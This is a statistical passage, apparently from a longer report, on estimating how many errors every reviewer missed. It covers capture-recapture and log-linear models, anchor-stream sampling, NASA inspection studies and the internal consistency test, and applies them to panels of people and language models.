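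| Assumption | Estimate (95% interval) | Bayesian estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No four-way interaction | 16,941 (5,304 to 28,579) | 14,071 (9,321 to 21,604) |
| ABA and HRW independent (ξ = 1) | 9,691 (8,074 to 11,308) | 9,359 (7,967 to 11,059) |
| ξ = 0.9 | 10,534 (8,738 to 12,330) | 10,155 (8,607 to 12,038) |
| ξ = 0.8 | 11,588 (9,568 to 13,607) | 11,147 (9,419 to 13,258) |
| ξ = 0.7 | 12,942 (10,636 to 15,249) | 12,419 (10,451 to 14,816) |

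The intervals are much narrower under independence, but this precision depends on the assumption being true. At ξ = 0.7, an odds ratio of only 1.43, the interval barely overlaps the one for independence.

Two studies using other data estimated 12,000 deaths (5,500 to 18,300) and 8,000 deaths (5,800 to 10,200). The figure of 9,691 lies inside both intervals, while 16,941 lies inside only the first. This slightly favours independence, although both studies are imprecise.

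The choice of pair also has a large effect. Applying the Lincoln–Petersen formula to each of the six pairs of lists gives totals from about 5,460 to 9,691, with the highest from the ABA and HRW pair. If most dependence in such data is positive, the pair with the highest total is probably the least dependent. This fits the paper's argument but doesn't show that the pair is independent.

The total would be 16,941 only if ξ for ABA and HRW were about 0.51, an odds ratio of nearly 2. The paper calls this a large amount of dependence and counts it as evidence against the higher figure. Yet Lum and Ball's correction for the American lists implies an odds ratio of about 2.4, so a value of 2 may not be unusual for lists of killings. Their odds ratios depend on the assumption in dispute, however, so they can't settle the matter. The total of 9,691 seems better supported than 16,941, but values up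 to about 13,000 remain quite plausible.

### Making one reviewer independent by random sampling

A team can create independence by controlling what one reviewer reads. Suppose that A and B check the whole example batch, while C is an expert who checks a random 40% of the items and misses no errors in them. The random selection alone determines whether C finds an error, so C's finds are independent of A's and B's. The table compares this expert with the original C, who also reads a random 40% here but overlooks the same kinds of error as before.

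| Detection pattern | Expert who misses nothing | Original C |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 160 | 80 |
| A and B only | 240 | 320 |
| A and C only | 80 | 32 |
| A only | 120 | 168 |
| B and C only | 40 | 16 |
| B only | 60 | 84 |
| C only | 120 | 24 |
| Nobody (missed by all) | 180 | 276 |

The model with only the AB term suits this design because it allows any dependence between A and B. With the perfect expert, it gives 120 × (240 + 120 + 60) / (160 + 80 + 40) = 180 missed errors, which is the true number. The all-pairs model also gives 180, but its standard error is 53, compared with 25 for the AB model. The team can drop the other two terms because the design makes them zero.

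Epidemiologists use this design to count cases of disease. Lyles, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics*, call the random sample an "anchor stream". In their example, a retirement community offers voluntary tests, which mostly attract people with symptoms, and then tests a random sample of residents. The paper shows that the random sample makes the Lincoln–Petersen and Chapman estimates valid without any assumption about who volunteers.

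They also give a more precise estimate. ψ is normally unknown, but under this design it equals the sampling rate, which the team chose. Dividing C's 120 additional finds by ψ gives a total of 700 + 120 / 0.4 = 1,000. The variance is 120 × (1 − 0.4) / 0.4² = 450, for a standard error of 21.

The proof requires four conditions. The team must draw the sample after the other reviewers have finished, so that the sample can't influence them. It must record the results for each item and link them across reviewers. Almost every sampled item must be checked, and every checked item must be classified correctly.

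By the same variance formula, if A and B both miss M errors and the team wants a standard error of s for the total, the expert has to check a share M / (M + s²) of the items. With 300 such errors, a standard error of 30 requires a 25% sample, and a standard error of 50 requires about 11%. M is unknown beforehand, so the team has to guess it or estimate it from a small pilot.

Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, address the case where the first stream records only positive results. Most review records are like this, because they list findings but not the items the reviewer examined and passed. Their estimate replaces the planned sampling rate with the actual rate among items that neither A nor B flagged. They also reduce the variance because the batch is finite, which is appropriate when the team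 cares only about the errors in this batch.

If the example batch had 5,000 items with at most one error each, their formula would give a standard error of about 20. The expert's sample alone, without A and B's findings, would give about 35. These methods count faulty items rather than errors. If one item can contain several errors, the errors in a sample are clustered, and the true uncertainty is larger than these formulas give.

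### False alarms and imperfect experts

The expert's sample can also correct for false alarms by the other reviewers. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) pools all the reviewers except the expert into one, who flags an item if any of them did, so the dependence between them no longer matters. The expert's verdicts on flagged items in the sample show what share of the flags are real, and the estimate counts only that share.

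Ge and colleagues applied the method to 1,029 breast cancer patients in Atlanta. Hospital reports flagged 83 of them as having a recurrence. Trained staff reviewed the records of 200 randomly chosen patients and found 31 true recurrences, 14 of which the reports had flagged. The reports had also flagged 3 sampled patients who had no recurrence, so about 82% of their flags were correct. The method gives 156 recurrences, with an interval from 119 to 199. The random sample alone gives 160, with a slightly wider interval from 113 to 206. Chapman's formula gives 178 because it counts the false alarms as cases.

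The pooled method's advantage over random sampling alone shrinks as false alarms increase. Ge and colleagues simulated 100 cases among 1,000 people with a 10% random sample. When 72% of the flags were correct, the pooled method lowered the standard deviation of the estimate from 28.6 to 23.6. When only 33% were correct, the method made almost no difference, while Chapman's formula gave an average of 303 cases instead of 100. A team whose model judges raise many false alarms would gain little from including the judges' findings in the estimate, though the findings would still help the team fix errors.

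An expert who overlooks errors is a more serious problem, because random selection does not make detection independent. In the 40% sample, the original C finds only 24 errors that A and B missed. The AB model then gives a total of about 831, the same as when C read the whole batch, because C still tends to miss the errors that A and B missed. The formula with a known ψ does even worse, giving 700 + 24 / 0.4 = 760, because it assumes that C would find every error in the sampled items.

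The team can check part of this assumption by having C read the sample without seeing A's and B's findings. A or B found 280 errors in the sampled items. An expert who misses nothing would find all 280, while the original C would find only 128. If the expert missed the same share of every kind of error, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate would still be accurate, but the estimate using a known ψ would be too low. If the expert mostly missed the hard errors, both estimates would be too low.

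An expert could pass this check, finding all 280, and still not recognise the 105 errors that nobody can recognise from the material. The estimated total would then be 895. The team could reduce this problem by giving the expert more than the reviewers had, such as the original specification, the ability to run the code, or much more time. In the cancer study, the staff could consult the patients' medical records, which is probably why treating their verdicts as correct was reasonable.

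### Using what is known about each error

When the difficulty of an error depends on features the team can record, called covariates, such as the error's type or the length of the file, the analyst can let the detection rates depend on them too. In the earlier batch of 500 easy and 500 hard errors, each of three reviewers has an 80% chance of finding an easy error and a 10% chance of finding a hard one. At least one of them finds 99.2% of the easy errors and 27.1% of the hard ones. Each hard error found therefore counts as 1 / 0.271 ≈ 3.7 errors, and each easy one as 1 / 0.992 ≈ 1.01. Adding up these weights gives the correct total of about 1,000, which the all-pairs model underestimates.

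Dulce Rubio and Kennedy combine covariates with a log-linear model for some of the reviewers. The analyst chooses a subset of the reviewers and looks only at errors that all the others missed. The method assumes that the highest-order interaction of the chosen reviewers is zero among these errors, given the covariates. If the subset includes all the reviewers, this is the usual assumption with covariates added. If it contains two reviewers, they must be independent, given the covariates, among the errors that the rest missed.

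The method works better with sparse tables because only the patterns it uses must contain finds. With five reviewers and a subset of three, it needs 7 nonempty patterns for each combination of covariates, compared with 31 for the full model. Dulce Rubio and Kennedy allow machine learning models to estimate how the patterns vary with the covariates, and add a correction that makes the estimated total less sensitive to moderate errors in those models.

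They describe their assumption as weaker than the usual one. It is more flexible because the analyst can choose the subset, but a particular choice may be worse. In the example batch, choosing B and C without covariates gives an estimate of 90 missed errors, the same as the model with the AB and AC terms and lower than the 135 from the all-pairs model. Covariates also can't help with errors that nobody can find, because such errors leave no records from which to estimate a detection rate.

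Dulce Rubio and Kennedy also offer a sensitivity analysis. If the analyst limits the size of the highest-order interaction to δ (delta) in either direction, then without covariates the number missed lies between the usual estimate multiplied by e^(−δ) and by e^δ. For the example batch, a δ of 0.575 gives a range from 76 to 240, which just reaches the true number. A team with good reason to expect ξ below 1 could ignore the lower half of this range.

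### Latent class models

If the team can't record what makes errors hard, it can try to infer groups of errors from the detection patterns. A latent class model assumes that each error belongs to one of several unobserved classes, that each reviewer has a fixed detection rate for each class, and that reviewers are independent within a class. This fits the idea of shared difficulty well, but *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* proves that the detection patterns determine the number missed only if there are at least twice as many reviewers as classes. Even the simplest model, with one class of easy errors and one of hard errors, therefore needs at least four reviewers.

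Two invented batches show what goes wrong with three reviewers. In each, all three reviewers have the same detection rates:

| | Batch 1 | Batch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harder errors | 750, each with a 40% chance of detection | 500, each with a 20% chance |
| Easier errors | 125, each with an 80% chance | 500, each with a 60% chance |
| Found by all three | 112 | 112 |
| Found by each pair only | 88 | 88 |
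| Found by each reviewer alone | 112 | 112 |
| Missed by all | 163 | 288 |

A two-class model fits both batches perfectly, and their seven observed counts are identical. No software can determine from these counts whether the reviewers missed 163 errors or 288. A fourth reviewer with the same detection rates would make the counts differ, but only by about five errors in each pattern, so reliable estimates would need a larger batch.

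The model can fail to determine the number missed even when it has fewer parameters than there are independent shares in the data. With three classes and five reviewers, for example, it has 17 parameters, and the 31 observed patterns provide 30 independent shares. The proof uses batches like the two above, in which all reviewers have equal detection rates within a class. The paper leaves open whether ruling out such cases would relax the limit.

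Some analysts use many more classes than the limit allows. The paper's simulations show that this causes problems in practice, and no known conditions guarantee that such an estimate will be accurate. Even within the limit, nobody has worked out what a latent class model assumes about how the observed patterns relate to the number missed. A team with four reviewers could fit two classes as a comparison, but the result would be harder to defend than an estimate from a random sample checked by a very good expert.

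## Tests against known totals

The most direct way to test these methods is to estimate a known total. Software engineers have done this with real and simulated inspectors, and statisticians have done part of it with lists of people. Few of the methods they tested were log-linear models with pairwise interactions, so much of the evidence is about overlap methods in general.

### Inspections of documents with known defects

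*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) uses records from two experiments at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in 1994 and 1995, in which software professionals inspected four requirements documents. Two were teaching examples, for a cash machine and a parking garage, and two described NASA's own satellite software. Each had 15 to 29 known defects. The organisers edited the documents between the experiments, so they count as eight in the analysis. Six to eight inspectors, working separately, read each one.

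The analysis formed every possible team of two to six inspectors from these records, such as the 20 teams of three that six people allow. It then estimated the total number of defects from each team's findings, using six estimators from wildlife research. These belong to four models:

- M0 assumes that all defects are equally easy to find and all inspectors equally good.
- Mt lets the inspectors differ. With two inspectors, its standard estimate is Lincoln–Petersen, and with more it makes the same assumption as the log-linear independence model.
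- Mh lets the defects differ in difficulty but treats the inspectors as equally good.
- Mth lets both differ.

None of the models has a term for the dependence between two particular inspectors. Mh and Mth do allow dependence from shared difficulty. The table gives the median error of the estimated total for three of the estimators:

| Model and estimator | Two inspectors | Three inspectors |
|---|---|---|
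| M0, maximum likelihood | −36% | −28% |
| Mt, maximum likelihood | −45% | −34% |
| Mh, jackknife | −52% | −28% |

Briand and colleagues considered a median error of more than 20% too large for practical use, and they recommended at least four inspectors. In their 1997 report on the same inspections, they put the median error of the Mh estimators at 5% to 16% with four or more inspectors. Most estimates were still too low. Having more defects in a document improved accuracy much less than having more inspectors. Accuracy improved as the number of defects per document rose from 6 to 12, mainly for some of the estimators, and hardly changed beyond that.

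They recommended the jackknife estimator for Mh. In its simplest form, it takes the number of defects that only one inspector found, multiplies it by (k − 1)/k for k inspectors, and adds the result to the total number found. With two inspectors, it adds half of these defects, so the estimate can never exceed one and a half times the total found. This helps explain why it did so badly for pairs.

In the example batch, 240 errors were each found by only one reviewer, so the jackknife adds 160 for a total of 920, a little closer to 1,000 than the all-pairs model's 895. In the earlier Beta(1, 8) batch, where three reviewers missed 720 of 990 errors, the jackknife adds only 144, while the all-pairs model adds 547. The jackknife's good results therefore may not carry over to reviewers who miss most of the errors. The jackknife also treats all reviewers as equally good. At NASA, letting inspectors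 differ as well as defects brought no significant improvement, but the inspectors there were experienced professionals, and two models and a human could differ much more.

These error figures are rough. Of the 139 possible pairs of inspectors, 27 found no defects in common, so the Lincoln–Petersen formula gave no estimate for them and the median excludes them. They would have produced very high estimates, so the figure of −45% somewhat exaggerates the tendency to underestimate. However, the known defects were only those that someone had noticed while writing the documents or in later development, and any defect that nobody noticed would make the true shortfall larger. The teams also share members and documents, so the sample size for statistical tests was only eight.

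### Extreme errors and corrections

Two of Anne Chao's estimators had smaller median errors with few inspectors, but they occasionally had very large errors. One estimate from a team of three was 15 times the true number. Briand, El Emam and Freimut point out in *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method* that a team can't rely on a usually accurate estimator if the team can't tell which estimates are inaccurate.

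One study combined the jackknife or a similar estimator with a graphical one, the detection profile method, which sorts the defects by how many inspectors found them, fits a falling curve, and takes as the total the last point where the curve is at least one half. This method can also fail. One team found 13 of the 15 defects in a document, and at least two inspectors found each of the 13, yet the fitted curve implies a total of about 28. A procedure that chose between the two methods was as accurate as either alone on the NASA documents and avoided the extreme errors.

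A team could also try to correct an estimator for its usual shortfall. If past estimates were typically 28% too low, the team would divide the next one by 0.72. Briand and colleagues tested this by leaving out one document at a time and calculating the correction from the other seven. The median error across all documents came close to zero, but estimates that had been much too low mostly stayed too low, and those that had been about right became too high. For the jackknife with two inspectors, the correction also multiplied the variance by about 3.7. A team that borrows a value of ξ from earlier batches could have the same problem.

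### Other inspection studies

*An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, by Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, also reports underestimates. Readers checked a text with 38 planted spelling and grammar errors. Making separate estimates for the errors that more than 40% of readers had found and for the rest reduced the shortfall but did not remove it. In a later experiment by Runeson and Wohlin with C programs, the Mt model gave overestimates. They attributed this to the inspectors having already found nearly all the defects.

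Simulation results have not always matched those from real inspections. Vander Wiel and Votta simulated five inspectors and 100 defects, and found that Mt did better than Mh and that jackknife estimates could be far too high. Briand and colleagues saw no such tendency in the NASA data. They suggest that real inspections with few defects may violate the models' assumptions more severely than the simulation did.

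Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues reviewed the literature since 1992 in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. Most of the software engineering studies evaluated estimators, and a majority recommended the jackknife for Mh. They call for more experience from practical use. Many of the evaluations also don't establish how reliable the confidence intervals are. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002) note in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections* that most research had looked only at point estimates.

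Asking inspectors what share of the defects they have found may work about as well as a statistical estimate. Briand and colleagues mention a study in which such answers had a median error of zero. The median can be zero even when many answers are far too high or too low, so this does not show that the inspectors' judgements were reliable. Still, a team considering a statistical estimate could check whether it is more accurate than the inspectors' guesses.

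According to Briand and colleagues, Ebrahimi (1997) modelled dependence between inspectors directly, extending Mt to cover inspectors who collaborate, and so find more of the same defects, and inspectors who specialise, and so find fewer. Briand and colleagues left this model out of their comparison because the NASA inspectors did neither, and they expected it to give much the same result as Mt. But the inspectors' results could still have been dependent because some defects are harder for everyone to find, so the NASA results don't show whether modelling dependence would have improved the estimates.

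### Deciding whether to inspect again

An estimate can be inaccurate and still lead to the right decision. Suppose an organisation wants inspections to find at least 57% of the defects in a document, and a team has found 20 of 30. An estimator that is 20% too low gives a total of 24, which puts the share found at 83%. The document passes, and this is the right decision because the true share, 67%, is also above the threshold.

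El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, used this standard in a simulation. Every simulated document had 30 defects, some easy to find and some hard. They varied the mix of the two types, the difference in difficulty, and the ability of the two inspectors, which gave 48 conditions with 1,000 inspections each. An inspector's chance of finding a defect was the inspector's ability multiplied by the defect's ease of detection. The inspectors did not influence each other, so any dependence between their findings came from some defects being harder for both to find.

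For each inspection, the simulation compared the reinspection decision based on the estimate with the correct one. It used two thresholds from a review of published code inspections: 57%, the average share of defects found, and 70%, the most common value. Chapman's estimator performed best and led to better decisions than never reinspecting, the usual practice in industry. The journal version, el Emam and Laitenberger (2001), adds that this estimator always produces a result and works well when its assumptions hold.

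This seems to contradict the advice to use at least four inspectors, but a yes-or-no decision requires less accuracy than estimating the total. The rule of never inspecting again was also easy to beat, because passing every document was usually wrong. In 38 of the 48 conditions, the two inspectors found less than 57% of the defects on average, and in 43 they found less than the 70% threshold. Always inspecting again would have been a harder rule to beat, since it would have been right most of the time without any estimate.

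Shared difficulty can also reverse the decision. In one condition, 10 defects are easy and 20 are hard, and each inspector has a 72% chance of finding an easy one and an 8% chance of finding a hard one. On average, each inspector finds 8.8 defects, 5.3 of which the other also finds, and together they find 12.3. Chapman's formula applied to these averages gives a total of about 14, so the inspectors appear to have found 86% of the defects when they have found 41%. The document would pass at either threshold, although it should fail both.

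### Treating one list as the whole population

Researchers can't add known members to a hidden population, but they can test their method on a smaller group whose size they know. In the internal consistency test, which Ernest Hook and Ronald Regal proposed in 2000, the analyst treats one list as the whole population. The analyst keeps only the people on that list, uses the other lists to estimate how many there are, and compares the estimate with the list's actual length.

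Binette and Steorts applied the test to data on modern slavery. In the British data, for example, local authorities recorded 94 potential victims. Of these, 40 were also on other organisations' lists, including three who were on more than one. The methods had to estimate the 94 from those 40 records. The researchers repeated this for every list in five data sets and dropped cases with fewer than 30 records, which left 11 tests with known totals from 77 to 4,812.

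They compared SparseMSE and dga with the independence model and LCMCR, a Bayesian latent class program run with up to ten classes. They measured error as the logarithm of the ratio of the estimate to the known total. This is zero when the estimate is perfect and negative when it is too low. The averages leave out one Dutch list on which the remaining lists had no overlap.

| Method | Mean log error | Equivalent average shortfall | Root mean square log error | Coverage of 95% intervals |
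|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseMSE | −0.17 | 16% | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Independence model | −0.29 | 25% | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| dga | −0.34 | 29% | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| LCMCR | −0.52 | 41% | 0.72 | 0.60 |

All four methods gave estimates that were too low on average. By root mean square error, individual estimates were typically too high or too low by a factor of 1.7 to 2.1. Apart from the excluded Dutch list, every interval that missed the known total was entirely below it.

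Binette and Steorts call the results "highly encouraging", but ten tests are too few to rank the methods with confidence. A method whose intervals cover the truth 80% of the time would have a 38% chance of succeeding in at least nine of ten tests. The independence model did about as well as the others, probably because the tests had so little overlap. No test had more than 23 people on two or more of the remaining lists, which is very few for estimating how the lists depend on each other.

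### Why the internal consistency test is lenient

Restricting the data to one list can remove much of the dependence that causes the bias. People on a list are often easier to find than people on none, and errors that one reviewer found are often easier for the others too. The same test on the example batch shows how much difference this makes. Each row takes one reviewer's finds as the known total and applies the Lincoln–Petersen formula to the other two:

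| Reviewer whose finds are the known total | Known total | Estimate from the other two | Error | Error of the same pair on the whole batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 560 | −7% | −21% |
| B | 500 | 480 | −4% | −19% |
| C | 380 | 336 | −12% | −25% |

A team that ran this test would see estimates that were off by 4% to 12%, although the same pairs underestimate the total for the whole batch by 19% to 25%. Among the errors C found, A and B have an odds ratio of 3.75 instead of 6. They also detect a larger share of these errors. A found 74% of them, compared with 60% of all errors in the batch.

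The test can't show whether there are errors that none of the reviewers can recognise. If the example batch contains 105 such errors, removing them would leave every number in the first four columns unchanged.

With three reviewers, the test also can't evaluate the all-pairs model, because setting one reviewer aside leaves only two. A fourth reviewer would allow it, but only for errors the fourth reviewer found. A bad result is therefore more informative than a good one. If a method can't estimate the number of errors on a known list, there is little reason to trust its estimate of the errors nobody found, unless it failed because there were too few counts.

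### Disputes over reliability

Statisticians have argued about these weaknesses for decades. In 1999 Richard Cormack, who had helped develop the methods for wildlife, wrote that many estimates in epidemiology were "not scientifically justified by the underlying data". Hook and Regal defended the method, and the exchange continued into 2000. Binette and Steorts report that almost the same argument recurred in 2019, when Whitehead and colleagues criticised the estimates of modern slavery and drew a reply from Vincent and colleagues, who had worked on key studies. Both disputes were about whether the assumptions were sound, whether small changes in the data altered the results, and how accurate the estimates were.

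The critics have a strong case on the assumptions, since the observed counts can't confirm the assumption that determines the number missed. Defenders can answer that ordinary surveys often can't reach victims of slavery, so multiple systems estimation may be the only technique available. That is a good reason to attempt an estimate, but it doesn't make the result more accurate. The internal consistency results give the defenders some support, because most estimates had the right order of magnitude even with very little overlap. However, these tests were easier than the real problem.

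Agreement between methods can be weak support for an estimate. The four methods gave similar estimates for New Orleans, where 12 people were on more than one list, and for the western United States, where 23 were. Binette and Steorts explain that with so little overlap, all four tend towards the estimate from the independence model. If the lists are dependent, the methods will share much the same bias. Some of the published studies also gave very narrow intervals because they did not account for uncertainty about which model to use.

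Binette and Steorts propose plotting the estimate as the data accumulate to check how much it depends on a few cases. The analyst adds the observed cases in random order, recalculating the estimate after each one, and repeats this for many random orders. If the estimate still makes large jumps near the end of the plot, a few more cases could change it. The check is easy to understand and could help settle arguments about robustness, but not about accuracy, because a biased estimate can also level off.

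### Testing panels of people and language models

Some of the AI review experiments described earlier are small tests of this kind, because their errors were known. Applying the Lincoln–Petersen formula to the published or reconstructed counts gives these errors in the estimated total:

| Pair of reviewers | Known errors | Estimated total | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-5.4, software material | 150 | 102 | −32% |
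| Claude, second and third runs, same material | 150 | 51 | −66% |
| Claude and GPT-5.4, news articles | 43 | 40 | −8% |
| Checking program and GPT-5.6 Terra, data tables | 140 | 133 | −5% |

All four estimates are too low, and the range is wide. The median shortfall of 45% for pairs of NASA inspectors lies between the two results for software material. But these tests used two reviewers and no human, so they can't show how much the pairwise terms of a log-linear model would help. The earlier experiments with both people and models can't show this either, because none reports how many known errors both missed.

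A proper test needs all eight counts from the overlap table for at least two models and a human, including the number of known errors that all of them missed. The list of errors must not come from the reviewers' own findings. Planted errors are convenient, but Briand and colleagues cite an objection from the 1980s that they are much easier to find than natural ones. Natural errors discovered later, through use of the software or much more thorough checking, would make a better test.

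Every reviewer should read all of the material without seeing the others' findings. Otherwise the test would measure the effects of the review process as well as those of shared difficulty. Several people should take the human role, because one person's blind spots may not be typical. The researchers should also fix the rules for matching findings, and choose the model or averaging method, before they look at the number that every reviewer missed. If they tried all eight pairwise models and reported whichever came closest, the result would be weak evidence of how well the method works when the answer is unknown.

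The test also has to be fairly large. In the example batch, the all-pairs estimate is 105 errors too low with a standard error of 42, so a study of that size would probably detect the bias. With 100 errors in the same proportions, the shortfall would be 10.5 and the standard error about 13, so chance could easily hide the bias. Checking the intervals takes many separate batches. If the true coverage is 95%, the measured coverage has a standard error of about 7 percentage points with 10 batches and about 2 with 100.

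Few teams could have people read that much material just for a test. But whenever they review material with known errors, they could publish the eight counts, broken down by type of error and by reviewer. Other researchers could then compare estimators across many small studies and see whether ξ is stable enough for one team to use another's value.
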